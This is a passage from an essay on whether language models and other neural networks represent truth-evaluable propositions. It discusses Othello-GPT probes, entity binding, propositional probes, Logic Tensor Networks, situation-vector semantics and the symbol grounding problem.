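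Cummins also thinks nobody would try to apply Tarski's method to "pictures, maps, graphs, or activation vectors". This is too strong for maps with a legend, as the three dots show. But he is right that a Tarskian account of a model's output sentences would not show that its activations have the same structure, so one has to examine the activations to find out whether they do.

### A board inside a network

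The best-known study uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small relative of the GPT language models, called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network had to predict a legal next move from only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", without ever receiving the rules or a picture of a board.

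On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues then trained a copy on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. The copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

To test whether the network tracked the board, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network.

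A flexible probe can find things that the network does not use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, and not Othello-GPT, may have computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They used a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it was right for up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Linear probes had reached only 75 per cent with the labels "black" and "white". The network codes discs as "mine" and "yours", so the direction that corresponds to black on one turn corresponds to white on the next. The content of such a state therefore depends on whose turn it is, much as the content of "It is late" depends on when it is said.

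Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. They added a vector to the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. This edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can combine the same parts in arrangements that did not occur in training. These parts affect what the network does, contrary to what one would expect from Fodor and McLaughlin's objection.

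The board state is a good candidate for a map. Its markers are "mine", "yours" and "empty", its 64 locations are the squares, and it is accurate if each square is as marked. Later work mostly confirms that the board is there. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports about 99.4 per cent accuracy for a linear probe at a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test with seven families of models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and also finds evidence of a learned board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) revives Smolensky's idea as a tool for analysis. It treats squares and colours as separate concepts, where earlier work had used an unconnected collection of probes.

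It is less clear how much of the network's behaviour depends on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and they suggest that the network takes shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are legal anyway. The usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, is instead that the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. Editing the board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods.

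*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives more reason for caution. It examined how trained networks extrapolate from a small amount of new information, assuming that a network with a model of the board would extrapolate in terms of the board. The Othello networks did this only weakly and tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a network may represent the board accurately and still not use much of that representation when it learns something new.

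### How language models keep track of who lives where

Othello-GPT is a toy, and its squares never change their names. A language model that reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" has to connect each person with the right country, which researchers call binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, proposes that the model adds matching tags to the activations. For the k-th pair of a person E and an attribute A, the activations are roughly

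Z_E = f_E(E) + b_E(k) and Z_A = f_A(A) + b_A(k)

The f terms carry the words' contents, and the b terms are the tags. Alice and Laos get tags for pair 0, while Bob and Peru get tags for pair 1. If researchers add b_E(1) − b_E(0) to Alice's activation and subtract it from Bob's, the model answers as though Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos.

That is close to the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since the same parts yield a different fact when rearranged. They could reply that the model must then have learned to implement a sentence-like system. But the binding is looser than grammar. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on longer lists and found three ways of retrieving a bound item. For example, a text might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. The researchers replaced the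 model's activation at the last token with one from another text, in which the question was about Ann, who came second and loved pie. If the model was looking up a position, it should now answer "jam", the second item in the original list. It should answer "ale" if it was looking up the name Ann, and "pie" if it was following a direct pointer to the answer.

All three mechanisms occurred. With twenty pairs, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where the model often picked an item near the right position. A causal model that combined the three mechanisms reached 95 per cent agreement with the language models' predictions. In a sentence of Tarski's language, a name either fills a predicate's empty place or doesn't, so nothing in it corresponds to choosing an item near the right position.

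A language model also does not always keep a single map of the scene. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed the open model Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects move between boxes. The probes did not find the contents of all the boxes in the activation at the final token. If the model represents the whole scene, it probably does so with activations spread over many tokens, and anyone evaluating that representation has to decide which activations belong together.

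### Reading propositions out of activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to turn activations into statements. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They generated random facts about pairs of people, giving each person a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They put the facts into simple template sentences, had GPT-3.5 rewrite these as short stories, and had the stories translated into Spanish.

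Their method first uses linear probes to detect which names, countries, occupations and foods an activation represents, if any. It then assigns each attribute to the name whose tag is most similar. To find a measure of similarity, the researchers erased the difference between the two pairs' tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where, and looked for changes that restored the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the binding. The method produces a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

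The researchers trained the probes only on the templates. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact in turn. The table gives the share of texts with all six facts right, and the overlap between the extracted and the correct facts. The overlap is the number of facts on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so a list with one wrong fact out of six scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

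| Text | All right, asking | All right, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with "Always answer the opposite" | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced their similarity measure with a random one, the overlap on the templates fell to 0.33. That is the score for finding every attribute but assigning half of them to the wrong person, so the method relies on the binding to match attributes to the right people.

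In the last two rows, the model resembles the schoolboy who is hopeless at geography. Its answers were wrong, but the probes still recovered much or nearly all of what the text had stated. Another test used texts about people in jobs that went against gender stereotypes. The probes were less biased than the answers but still showed some bias, and some of the distortion had apparently entered when the model connected people with jobs.

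The propositions are less sentence-like than the notation suggests. Each kind of attribute went with exactly one predicate, so the method outputs "LivesIn" whenever it finds a country, without having to identify the predicate. It cannot represent the negation in "Greg has never lived in Peru" or a relation between two people, as in "John loves Mary". With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. The pairings came from the activations, but the researchers supplied the logical form. Because the facts were invented, a match shows only that the state agrees with the text.

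### Do models hallucinate because they lack propositions?

A model hallucinates when it presents false or made-up information as fact. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) attributes this to the "truth representation problem". It argues that models represent the meanings of tokens, but only propositions can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what a system without propositions writes. The paper defines a proposition as a discrete, recombinable unit that has a truth value or a probability, that one can find and change independently of others, and that training or design has linked to a checkable state of affairs.

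A network's representation of the disc on a single Othello square comes close to meeting this definition. Researchers can find it and change it, the rest of the network responds appropriately, and training has linked it, at least indirectly, to the position in the game. Researchers can also find how a language model represents who lives where in a text it has just processed, and swap the answers. Steven Pinker's remark that there is "nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", which the paper sets out to develop, is therefore too strong.

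The argument is stronger for facts that a model has stored in its weights. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek" and thereby made "Moscow" less probable as the capital of Russia. Those two facts were evidently not independent units. But the paper attributes the problem to models representing propositions in their middle layers, and says they do this because of training after the main round. The main round already sets the weights of every layer, and researchers could read the board from Othello-GPT's middle layers even though the model had no later training.

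A failure to represent propositions also cannot explain the Tulu model's wrong answers, because the probes recovered the right facts from the same activations. This does not refute the paper, which claims only that a model must represent propositions to avoid hallucinating. It does count against treating that failure as the main cause of hallucination, as does the fact that a model with a separate unit for every proposition could still store false ones.

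As a remedy, the paper suggests giving each basic proposition its own vector, independent of all the others. This revives an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* that he later gave up because even simple propositions can exclude one another. In Othello, for example, a disc that is "mine" cannot be "yours". The paper therefore treats independence as an ideal for engineers and allows some exceptions.

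In a footnote, the paper grants that maps can be truth-bearers but sets them aside because language models are "primarily textual machines". That phrase describes the models' inputs and outputs. Othello-GPT also takes in and produces only sequences of tokens, yet the internal states researchers found in it are easier to describe as a board than as a list of sentences.

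## Can satisfaction be defined over vectors?

Tarski's clauses work for objects of any kind, including lists of numbers. In the little world of two cities and two countries, for example, a logician could let Riga be (1, 0, 0, 0), Tallinn (0, 1, 0, 0), Latvia (0, 0, 1, 0) and Estonia (0, 0, 0, 1). "Is in" then becomes a four-by-four table M, with a 1 in the cells for (Riga, Latvia) and (Tallinn, Estonia) and a 0 in the other fourteen. The truth value of "a is in b" is

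Σ_i Σ_j a_i M_ij b_j

which comes to 1 for Riga and Latvia and to 0 for Riga and Estonia. To negate a sentence, one subtracts its value from 1.

Edward Grefenstette's *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (2013) develops constructions of this kind, in which verbs are arrays of numbers (tensors) that return truth values. Emerson and Copestake's *Functional Distributional Semantics* (2016) reports that Grefenstette proved that tensors cannot express "every" and "some". Roughly, this is because operations like the double sum above are linear, so doubling an input doubles the output, whereas "something is in Latvia" is no truer if two cities are there than if one is. Neural networks contain non-linear steps, so this limit doesn't apply to them. *A vector logic for extensional formal semantics* (2024) proves that a homomorphism, a translation that preserves how parts combine, exists between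 a standard truth-based semantics and a vector space. A companion paper, *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics* (2026), covers intensional semantics, which also deals with words such as "necessarily".

So satisfaction can be defined over vectors. But the table M only lists the pairs that stand in the relation, and Field's complaint about lists applies to it too. Several research groups have instead tried to learn the vectors and functions from data.

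### Predicates as learned functions

Guy Emerson and Ann Copestake start from the idea that a word and the thing it describes need different kinds of representation. In their framework, functional distributional semantics, a vector describes an entity, such as one particular pepper. A predicate is a function that takes this vector and returns the probability that the predicate is true of the entity. In their 2016 system, entity vectors consist of 0s and 1s, and the function is

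t(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x − b)))

where the weights w and the number b belong to the predicate. Suppose the first feature marks hollow things and the second marks roots, and "pepper" has the weights 4 and −4, with b = 1. A pepper with the vector (1, 0) gets 0.95, and a carrot with the vector (0, 1) gets 0.007. (In the real system, the features have no such labels.) Tarski's "x satisfies 'pepper'" thus becomes a matter of degree, which Emerson and Copestake interpret as how likely a speaker is to judge the word applicable.

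They separate this from the question of which entities to expect. Purple peppers are rare, so a shopper who hears only "pepper" shouldn't expect a purple one, but someone who sees one may still call it a pepper. The function for "pepper" represents whether the word applies to an entity, and a separate probability distribution represents how likely each entity is. The separation also makes it easy to combine predicates. If an entity gets 0.95 for "pepper" and 0.9 for "green", it is a green pepper with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

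Text contains words but no entities, so the program has to infer a hidden entity for each noun and verb in a sentence, with events counting as entities too. "Dogs chase cats" involves a chasing, a chaser and something chased. In the program's model of how text is produced, a situation made of such entities comes first. Each predicate in the vocabulary is true or false of each entity, and the speaker then picks one of the true predicates for each, preferring common words. Training adjusts the weights so that this process makes the actual words probable.

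Emerson and Copestake trained the system on about 31 million combinations of a verb with its subject, its object or both, from a 2008 copy of Wikipedia. They tested whether words with similar functions were also words that people rate as similar. On one standard list, the correlation with human ratings was 0.26 for nouns and 0.14 for verbs. The best version of an ordinary word-vector method, trained on the same data, reached 0.45 and 0.27. The system was less likely than the word-vector method to treat merely associated words, such as "law" and "lawyer", as similar. The researchers meant the test only as a check that the system was learning something reasonable.

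However, the test did not measure whether any statement was true. The researchers had also removed proper nouns from the data, so nothing in the system corresponded to Tarski's clause for names. Because the assumed speaker always chooses a true predicate, training treats every sentence in the corpus as correct. The system therefore could not have detected a false claim in Wikipedia, such as that carrots are hollow.

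Later papers extended the framework and called the entity vectors "pixies". *Autoencoding Pixies* (2020) points out that three red peppers with the same features share one pixie. "This pepper is mine" must therefore have the same truth value for all three, unless ownership is among the features. *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (2023) also gives truth values to pairs of pixies, which a relation such as "is in" requires.

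Quantifiers were again the hard part. A natural rule makes "every pepper is green" true if the probability that something is green, given that it is a pepper, equals 1, and "some pepper is green" true if that probability is above 0. But as *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* (2017) acknowledges, every predicate in the system has a nonzero probability of being true of every pixie, so the rule makes even "some pepper is a democracy" true. Those probabilities never reach 1 either, so no statement with "every" is true, not even "every pepper is a vegetable". Emerson addressed this problem in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020) by treating a vague predicate as a probability distribution over sharp ones. To evaluate the sentence, one draws a definite boundary for "pepper" and another for "green", checks whether the sentence is true with those boundaries,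 and averages the results over many draws.

### Fuzzy truth and satisfied axioms

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), begin with logical formulas instead of text. A user writes axioms in ordinary logical notation, with names, predicates, "not", "and", "every" and so on. The system interprets each name as a vector and each predicate as a function from vectors to a number between 0 and 1, usually a neural network. The rest comes from fuzzy logic, a family of logics in which a truth value can be any number in that range. With the operations that *logLTN* (2023) gives as examples, the clauses are:

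- "P(s, t)" has the value that the network for P computes from the vectors for s and t.
- "Not F" has the value 1 − x, where x is the value of F.
- "F and G" has the value xy, where y is the value of G.
- "F or G" has the value x + y − xy.

Suppose the network for "in" returns 0.92 for in(Riga, Latvia) and 0.15 for in(Riga, Estonia). "Riga is not in Estonia" gets 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. "Riga is in Latvia and not in Estonia" gets 0.92 × 0.85, or about 0.78.

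The 0.78 depends partly on the choice of fuzzy logic. *LTNtorch* (2024), a software library for building these systems, also offers the Gödel version, in which a conjunction has the lower of the two values, and the Łukasiewicz version, in which one adds the values, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. These give 0.85 and 0.77. The product rule also lowers a sentence's value when the sentence is joined to itself, so "Riga is in Latvia and Riga is in Latvia" gets only 0.85. A translator trying to preserve the English meaning of "and" has no obvious reason to pick one rule over another.

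It's also unclear what 0.92 measures. It can hardly be a degree of truth, because "Riga is in Latvia" is not vague in the way that "Malik is tall" is. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), a later and fuller account of the system, describes a formula's value as "the system's degree of confidence in the truth" of the formula. But confidence is closer to evidence than to truth, and the numbers are also poor measures of confidence. Riga cannot be in both countries, so confidences in the two statements should add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.07. Multiplication is also the wrong rule, because it treats the two parts of the conjunction as independent. If Riga is in Latvia, it is not in Estonia, so the conjunction deserves exactly as much confidence as "Riga is in Latvia" alone.

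The user can reduce the first problem by adding an axiom that nothing is in both countries. For Riga, the axiom's value is currently 1 − 0.92 × 0.15 = 0.86, and training would raise it by lowering the 0.92 or the 0.15.

To evaluate "every" and "some", the program averages over a batch of n examples. If u_1 to u_n are the values of F for the examples, the rules in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to records such as loan applications, are

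"for every x, F": 1 − ((1/n) Σ_i (1 − u_i)^p)^(1/p)

"for some x, F": ((1/n) Σ_i u_i^p)^(1/p)

The user chooses p, and a larger p makes "every" stricter. Suppose F is completely true of 99 loan applications and completely false of one. On Tarski's definition, that one failure makes "for every x, F" false. The average instead gives it 0.99 if p is 1, 0.9 if p is 2 and 0.37 if p is 10. If F is completely true of one application and false of the other 99, "for some x, F" is true, but with p = 2 it gets 0.1. Averages are useful in training because a small change in any example changes the result slightly, so the training procedure can calculate which way to adjust the weights, but they are much less suitable as an account of what "every" means.

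Training a Logic Tensor Network means searching for the weights, and thus the interpretation, that give the conjunction of all the axioms the highest truth value. *Faster-LTN* (2021), which uses the method to detect objects in images, calls this the problem of best satisfiability. Tarski worked in the opposite direction, taking an interpretation as given and asking which sentences were true under it.

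The 2016 paper applied the method to completing a body of knowledge and to predicting data. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) explains that in the first kind of task, the system fills in missing facts by choosing values that make the general rules as true as possible. If the axioms place Riga in Latvia and state that everything in Latvia is in Europe, the network for "in" should learn to put Riga in Europe. If the axioms wrongly place Riga in Estonia, the network will learn to put Riga in Estonia.

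Vectors that come from measurements can help. Suppose the vector for Riga contains its latitude and longitude, and "in" is a function the network has learned from thousands of correctly labelled places. An axiom that puts Riga in Estonia would then conflict with what the network has learned about nearby points, and the value of the whole set of axioms would probably stay low. But this conflict depends on the measured coordinates and the correct labels, which connect the network to real places. A vector that training has adjusted only to suit the axioms has no such connection with the city.

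### Truth across sampled situations

A sentence can also be true in some circumstances and false in others, and another group of proposals builds its meaning from this pattern. In *Distributional formal semantics* (2021), Venhuizen, Hendriks and colleagues represent a sentence by its truth values in many sampled situations, each of which is a complete state of some small world. (Logicians call these situations models, which invites confusion with language models.)

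If there are four situations and "Charlie plays soccer" is true only in the first two, its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). "Charlie is outside" is true in the first three, so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0). The usual clauses apply position by position. The vector for "Charlie does not play soccer" is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the vector for the conjunction of the two original sentences is (1, 1, 0, 0), because both are true only in the first two situations.

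The probability of a sentence is the share of 1s in its vector, so soccer has probability 1/2 and being outside has 3/4. Inference uses conditional probability:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Given that Charlie plays soccer, the probability that he is outside is (1/2) / (1/2) = 1. Given that he is outside, the probability that he plays soccer is (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. So in this sample, without anyone writing a rule about soccer and the outdoors, "Charlie plays soccer" implies "Charlie is outside", while the second sentence only makes the first more likely.

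The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) corresponds to a truth condition because it specifies the situations in which the sentence would be true. To get a truth value, we also need to know which of the four situations is the actual one.

The implication also depends on the sample. Suppose a fifth situation has Charlie playing soccer in a sports hall. The vectors become (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the probability that he is outside, given that he plays soccer, falls from 1 to 2/3. The first four situations could not show whether soccer has to take place outside or merely happened to. *Distributed Situation Models* (Brasoveanu, 2026) finds that sampling situations sequentially made earlier systems underestimate inferences that people tend to make, such as that a pencil is roughly vertical when they hear it is in a cup. Brasoveanu instead draws situations from a pool of consistent ones, using a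 procedure designed to select each in proportion to its probability. After training on 250,000 of these samples, his system captured the inferences accurately.

Venhuizen and colleagues use their vectors for negation, for pronouns that refer back to something, and for presuppositions, such as the assumption in "Charlie stopped playing" that he had been playing. *Expectation-based Comprehension* (Venhuizen, Crocker and Brouwer, 2019) builds a similar representation word by word to model how hard each word is for a human reader. This work tests a theory of reading and has no bearing on whether the sentences are true.

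### Learning to interpret a new sentence

Situation vectors come from Stefan Frank's work on how people understand stories and sentences. In *Sentence Comprehension as the Construction of a Situational Representation*, Frank trained a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary, to turn a sentence into a vector for the situation it describes. *Connectionist semantic systematicity* (Frank, Haselager and van Rooij, 2009) presented such a network as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because it could interpret new combinations of words without implementing a symbol system.

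Their world contains three people (Charlie, Heidi and Sophia), three games, three toys and four locations. Forty-four basic propositions describe everything that can happen in it, and each situation vector has 150 numbers. In *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2025) repeated the experiment with newer networks and a harder test. They trained each network on about 6,500 sentences and held out four kinds of sentence for testing. The easiest only replaced a word with a synonym. Others swapped the people in sentences about who beats whom, or combined a game with a place in a new way. The hardest paired a person and a toy that never appeared together in training, such as Charlie and the doll.

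The score for a proposition a after the network has processed a sentence z compares P(a given z) with P(a). If the sentence makes the proposition more likely, the score is

(P(a given z) − P(a)) / (1 − P(a))

and if it makes it less likely, one divides by P(a) instead. In the four-situation example, learning that Charlie is outside raises the probability of soccer from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a score of 1/3. Learning that he plays soccer raises the probability that he is outside from 3/4 to 1, which gives the maximum score of 1.

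A network that reads "Charlie beats Heidi" could get a high score even if it learned only that somebody won and somebody lost. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil therefore also scored competing propositions, such as "Heidi wins" and "Charlie loses", and subtracted the result from the original score. A positive difference means that the network distinguished the described event from similar ones.

The version of the study that Brasoveanu and Dotlačil published in 2026 covered 140 trained networks of seven types. On the easy tests, networks of similar size did about equally well. On the hardest test, two kinds of recurrent network with gates, which control what the running summary keeps, did significantly better than transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A recurrent network without gates did not. Adding a second set of numbers that described the entities in the situation improved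 scores on the hardest test for most types of network. This somewhat supports formal semantics, which has always treated entities as basic, and it fits Emerson and Copestake's decision to give entities their own vectors.

Other experiments also found that networks learn interpretation only in part. Paperno (2022), in *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models*, invented a world in which everybody has, for example, exactly one friend and one enemy, and trained networks to identify the person a phrase refers to. The networks did this well only with a great deal of data, a carefully paced order of examples, and phrases they could interpret from left to right. In "Ann's friend's enemy", a network can find Ann, then her friend, then the friend's enemy, but in "the enemy of the friend of Ann" it has to keep the whole chain in memory until it reaches Ann.

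Negation can be harder still. In *Logic Satisfiability as a Probe for Inductive Biases in Neural Networks* (2025), networks could usually handle combinations of logical operators missing from their training data. But when the missing combination was "not" applied to another operator, ordinary transformers failed on even the simplest sentences. They seemed to need a separate "not" for each operator, whereas Tarski's definition needs only one clause for negation. Building explicit structure into the network helped in two cases out of three, though performance still lagged well behind.

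Large language models may not fail in the same way, since the networks in Brasoveanu and Dotlačil's first round had only about 66,000 parameters and were trained on a few thousand sentences about toys and games. But the experiments show that a network can get many truth conditions right without learning the general rules that generate them, so success on familiar sentences is weak evidence that it has learned the rules.

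### Logical readings of ordinary networks

All these systems had logic or truth values built into their design or training targets. Language models generally don't, so a logical reading has to come after training. In *Connectionist Model Generation*, Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler describe an early difficulty in connecting networks with logic. Networks did well with propositional logic, whose smallest units are whole statements, but it was not obvious what kind of network could both learn and support a logical reading once objects and relations were involved.

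In Hannes Leitgeb's interpreted dynamical systems, a researcher pairs states of a network with propositions. "If A, then normally B" holds of the network if the network settles into a state that includes the one for B when it is given the state for A and left to run. The network need not contain a formula for the conditional, because the conditional describes what the network does. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's more general notion of a semantic encoding defines when a network correctly encodes a given body of logical knowledge. In both cases, someone has to choose the mapping between states and logical interpretations before the definition can be applied.

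Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a method that anyone can apply to a finished network. They take a set of possible worlds, which in practice are inputs with their labels, such as pictures of handwritten digits marked with the right digit. A proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true, so "the image depicts a 3" is the set of pictures labelled 3. To interpret a neuron, which is a single unit of the network, they record its activation in every world. Each world w_k then has its probability multiplied by exp(x_k), where x_k is the neuron's activation there, and the results rescaled to sum to 1. The neuron's strength as a reason for a proposition A is

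½ log(new odds of A / old odds of A)

Suppose there are four initially equally probable pictures, two of a 3, one of an 8 and one of a 1, and a neuron has the activations 2, 1, 0 and −1 on them. The odds of "the image depicts a 3" start at 1 and become (e² + e) / (1 + e⁻¹) = e², or about 7.4, so the neuron is a reason of strength 1 for that proposition. Hornischer and Leitgeb also give a purely logical reading, on which the neuron represents the set of worlds where its activation is positive. Here that set contains just the two pictures of a 3, so the two readings seem to agree.

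But the same neuron is a stronger reason (about 1.15) for "the image does not depict a 1". Hornischer and Leitgeb regard it as an advantage that one neuron can support several propositions, because neurons in real networks often respond to several things at once. But the method then only measures support for the propositions the researcher asks about, and doesn't identify one of them as what the neuron represents.

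They tested the method by changing activations. In a small network that recognises digits, they took the 20 neurons of one layer that counted most strongly against a digit and pushed each in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from recognising it. Making the network recognise a particular digit that was not there was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits.

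They also tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which had to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. For each sentiment, they identified the five positions in the last layer's activation that were the strongest reasons for it. By changing those positions and five opposing ones, they turned correct "positive" answers into "negative" ones in 97.9 per cent of cases, and the reverse in 98.6 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they look because, with only two possible answers, anything that disrupts one tends to produce the other. Similar changes also made the model's free text about the film *Titanic* noticeably warmer or colder, which supports the method.

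The result still depends on the labels. Across the sampled pictures, "the image depicts a 3" and "somebody labelled the image 3" pick out the same set of worlds, so the method treats them as the same proposition. Their truth values differ only when a label is wrong. The researchers mention that someone may have written what looks like a 7 while meaning a 1, and suggest that one could add such information to the worlds. That would help, but a person would again have to supply the information.

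### What somebody has to supply

Suppose the only available atlas places Riga in Estonia, when it is actually in Latvia. If a corpus repeats the mistake, a functional distributional semantics model will be trained on it as though the writers had chosen true predicates. If a user copies the mistake into the axioms, a Logic Tensor Network will be trained to satisfy it. If someone builds a small world from the atlas, "Riga is in Estonia" will get the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), and Hornischer and Leitgeb's method will find neurons that are reasons for the label "Estonia". In each case, the computation may be correct even though the sentence is false.

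Better inputs reduce the risk. *Learning Functional Distributional Semantics with Visual Data* (2022) ties pixies to pictures, so a vector for a pepper comes from an image of a pepper, not just from sentences about peppers. But people still choose the pictures and the words that go with them.

Making the microworld as big as the real world can't avoid the problem either. Frank and Haselager (2006), in *Robust Semantic Systematicity and Distributed Representations in a Connectionist Model*, use a microworld because the real world is too complex to implement. Even 44 yes-or-no propositions have 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations before the impossible ones are ruled out, and each further proposition doubles the number. In a microworld, the experimenter knows what every word stands for and which situations are possible, so each sentence has a definite truth value in each situation, but a language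 model's activations come without this information.

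## What connects a model's internal states to particular things in the world?

If one of a language model's activations is about Riga, something other than an experimenter's choice must connect it with the city.

Programmers connected the symbols in early AI programs to particular things by hand. SHRDLU, a program from 1968 that moved virtual blocks on command, used "block" for those objects because its programmer had written it that way. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean something without a person to interpret them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined somebody who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every string of characters they look up leads only to more characters.

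Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same difficulty for networks that compute with vectors. They discuss Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, in which two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they assume instead that the castaways never notice the switch, which still leaves the worry about meaning.

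Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation to another. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does, and a network trained on millions of these lifelong recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "coconut" to the look of coconuts, but it would still only have learned to continue recordings of other people's lives. They conclude that referential grounding is the connection that matters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

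Philosophers have several theories of content, which try to explain what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activation, R, that usually appears when a text is about Riga. When R is present, the model treats the place under discussion as the capital of Latvia. But R also appears in a few texts about the town of Riga in Monroe County, New York. We can compare the theories by using each to determine what R represents and whether its appearance in the texts about the New York town is a mistake.

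### Correlation leaves no room for error

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. As Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, explain, smoke carries information about fire because the two tend to occur together, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Mutual information measures how strong such a link is:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

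The sum runs over every combination of a value of X and a value of Y. It is zero if knowing one variable tells you nothing about the other.

Suppose that, of 1,000 passages, 100 are about the Latvian city and 10 are about the New York town, and that R appears in 90 of the passages about the city, all 10 about the town, and no others. The mutual information between R and "the passage is about the Latvian city" is 0.34 bits, while between R and "the passage is about a place called Riga" it is 0.42 bits. If R represents whatever it shares the most information with, it represents a place called Riga rather than the Latvian city, and is therefore correct in the passages about the town.

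R was also missing from ten passages about the city. Suppose those ten call it "the Latvian capital" and never use its name, while the others do. Then R perfectly matches "the passage is about a place called Riga and uses the name", which gives 0.47 bits, the maximum for a state that appears in a tenth of the passages. On that reading, R is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because one can always replace "the city" with "the city or whatever else sets off the state".

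Mutual information is also symmetric, so the city carries as much information about R as R does about the city, but nobody thinks that Riga represents an activation. Moreover, mutual information is an average over many cases, whereas a truth value belongs to a single occasion. For example, smoke from a theatre's smoke machine slightly weakens the correlation between smoke and fire without itself being false.

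Some critics doubt that a model trained on text even has the right correlations. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people constantly talk about absent, past and fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But the relevant correlation need not be with what is nearby. If Riga had been in another country, people would have written different sentences about it, and a model trained on those sentences would have had different activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model with someone who knows of enriched uranium only from hearsay but can still think about it, much as Luke referred to Peano through other people's words.

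A defender of Harnad can reply that hearsay works for people because they have seen and handled some of the things they have words for, and can build on those. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from organisms in depending completely on human go-betweens. Still, direct perception would not solve the disjunction problem, since a camera would respond the same way to Riga and to a good enough film set of it.

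### What training selected the state to do

According to teleosemantics, a state represents what evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing. Similarly, a diseased heart that fails to pump is still supposed to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts that did. The theory also explains why Riga doesn't represent R. Training adjusted R to fit the facts about Riga, or at least the texts about it, and there was no adjustment in the other direction.

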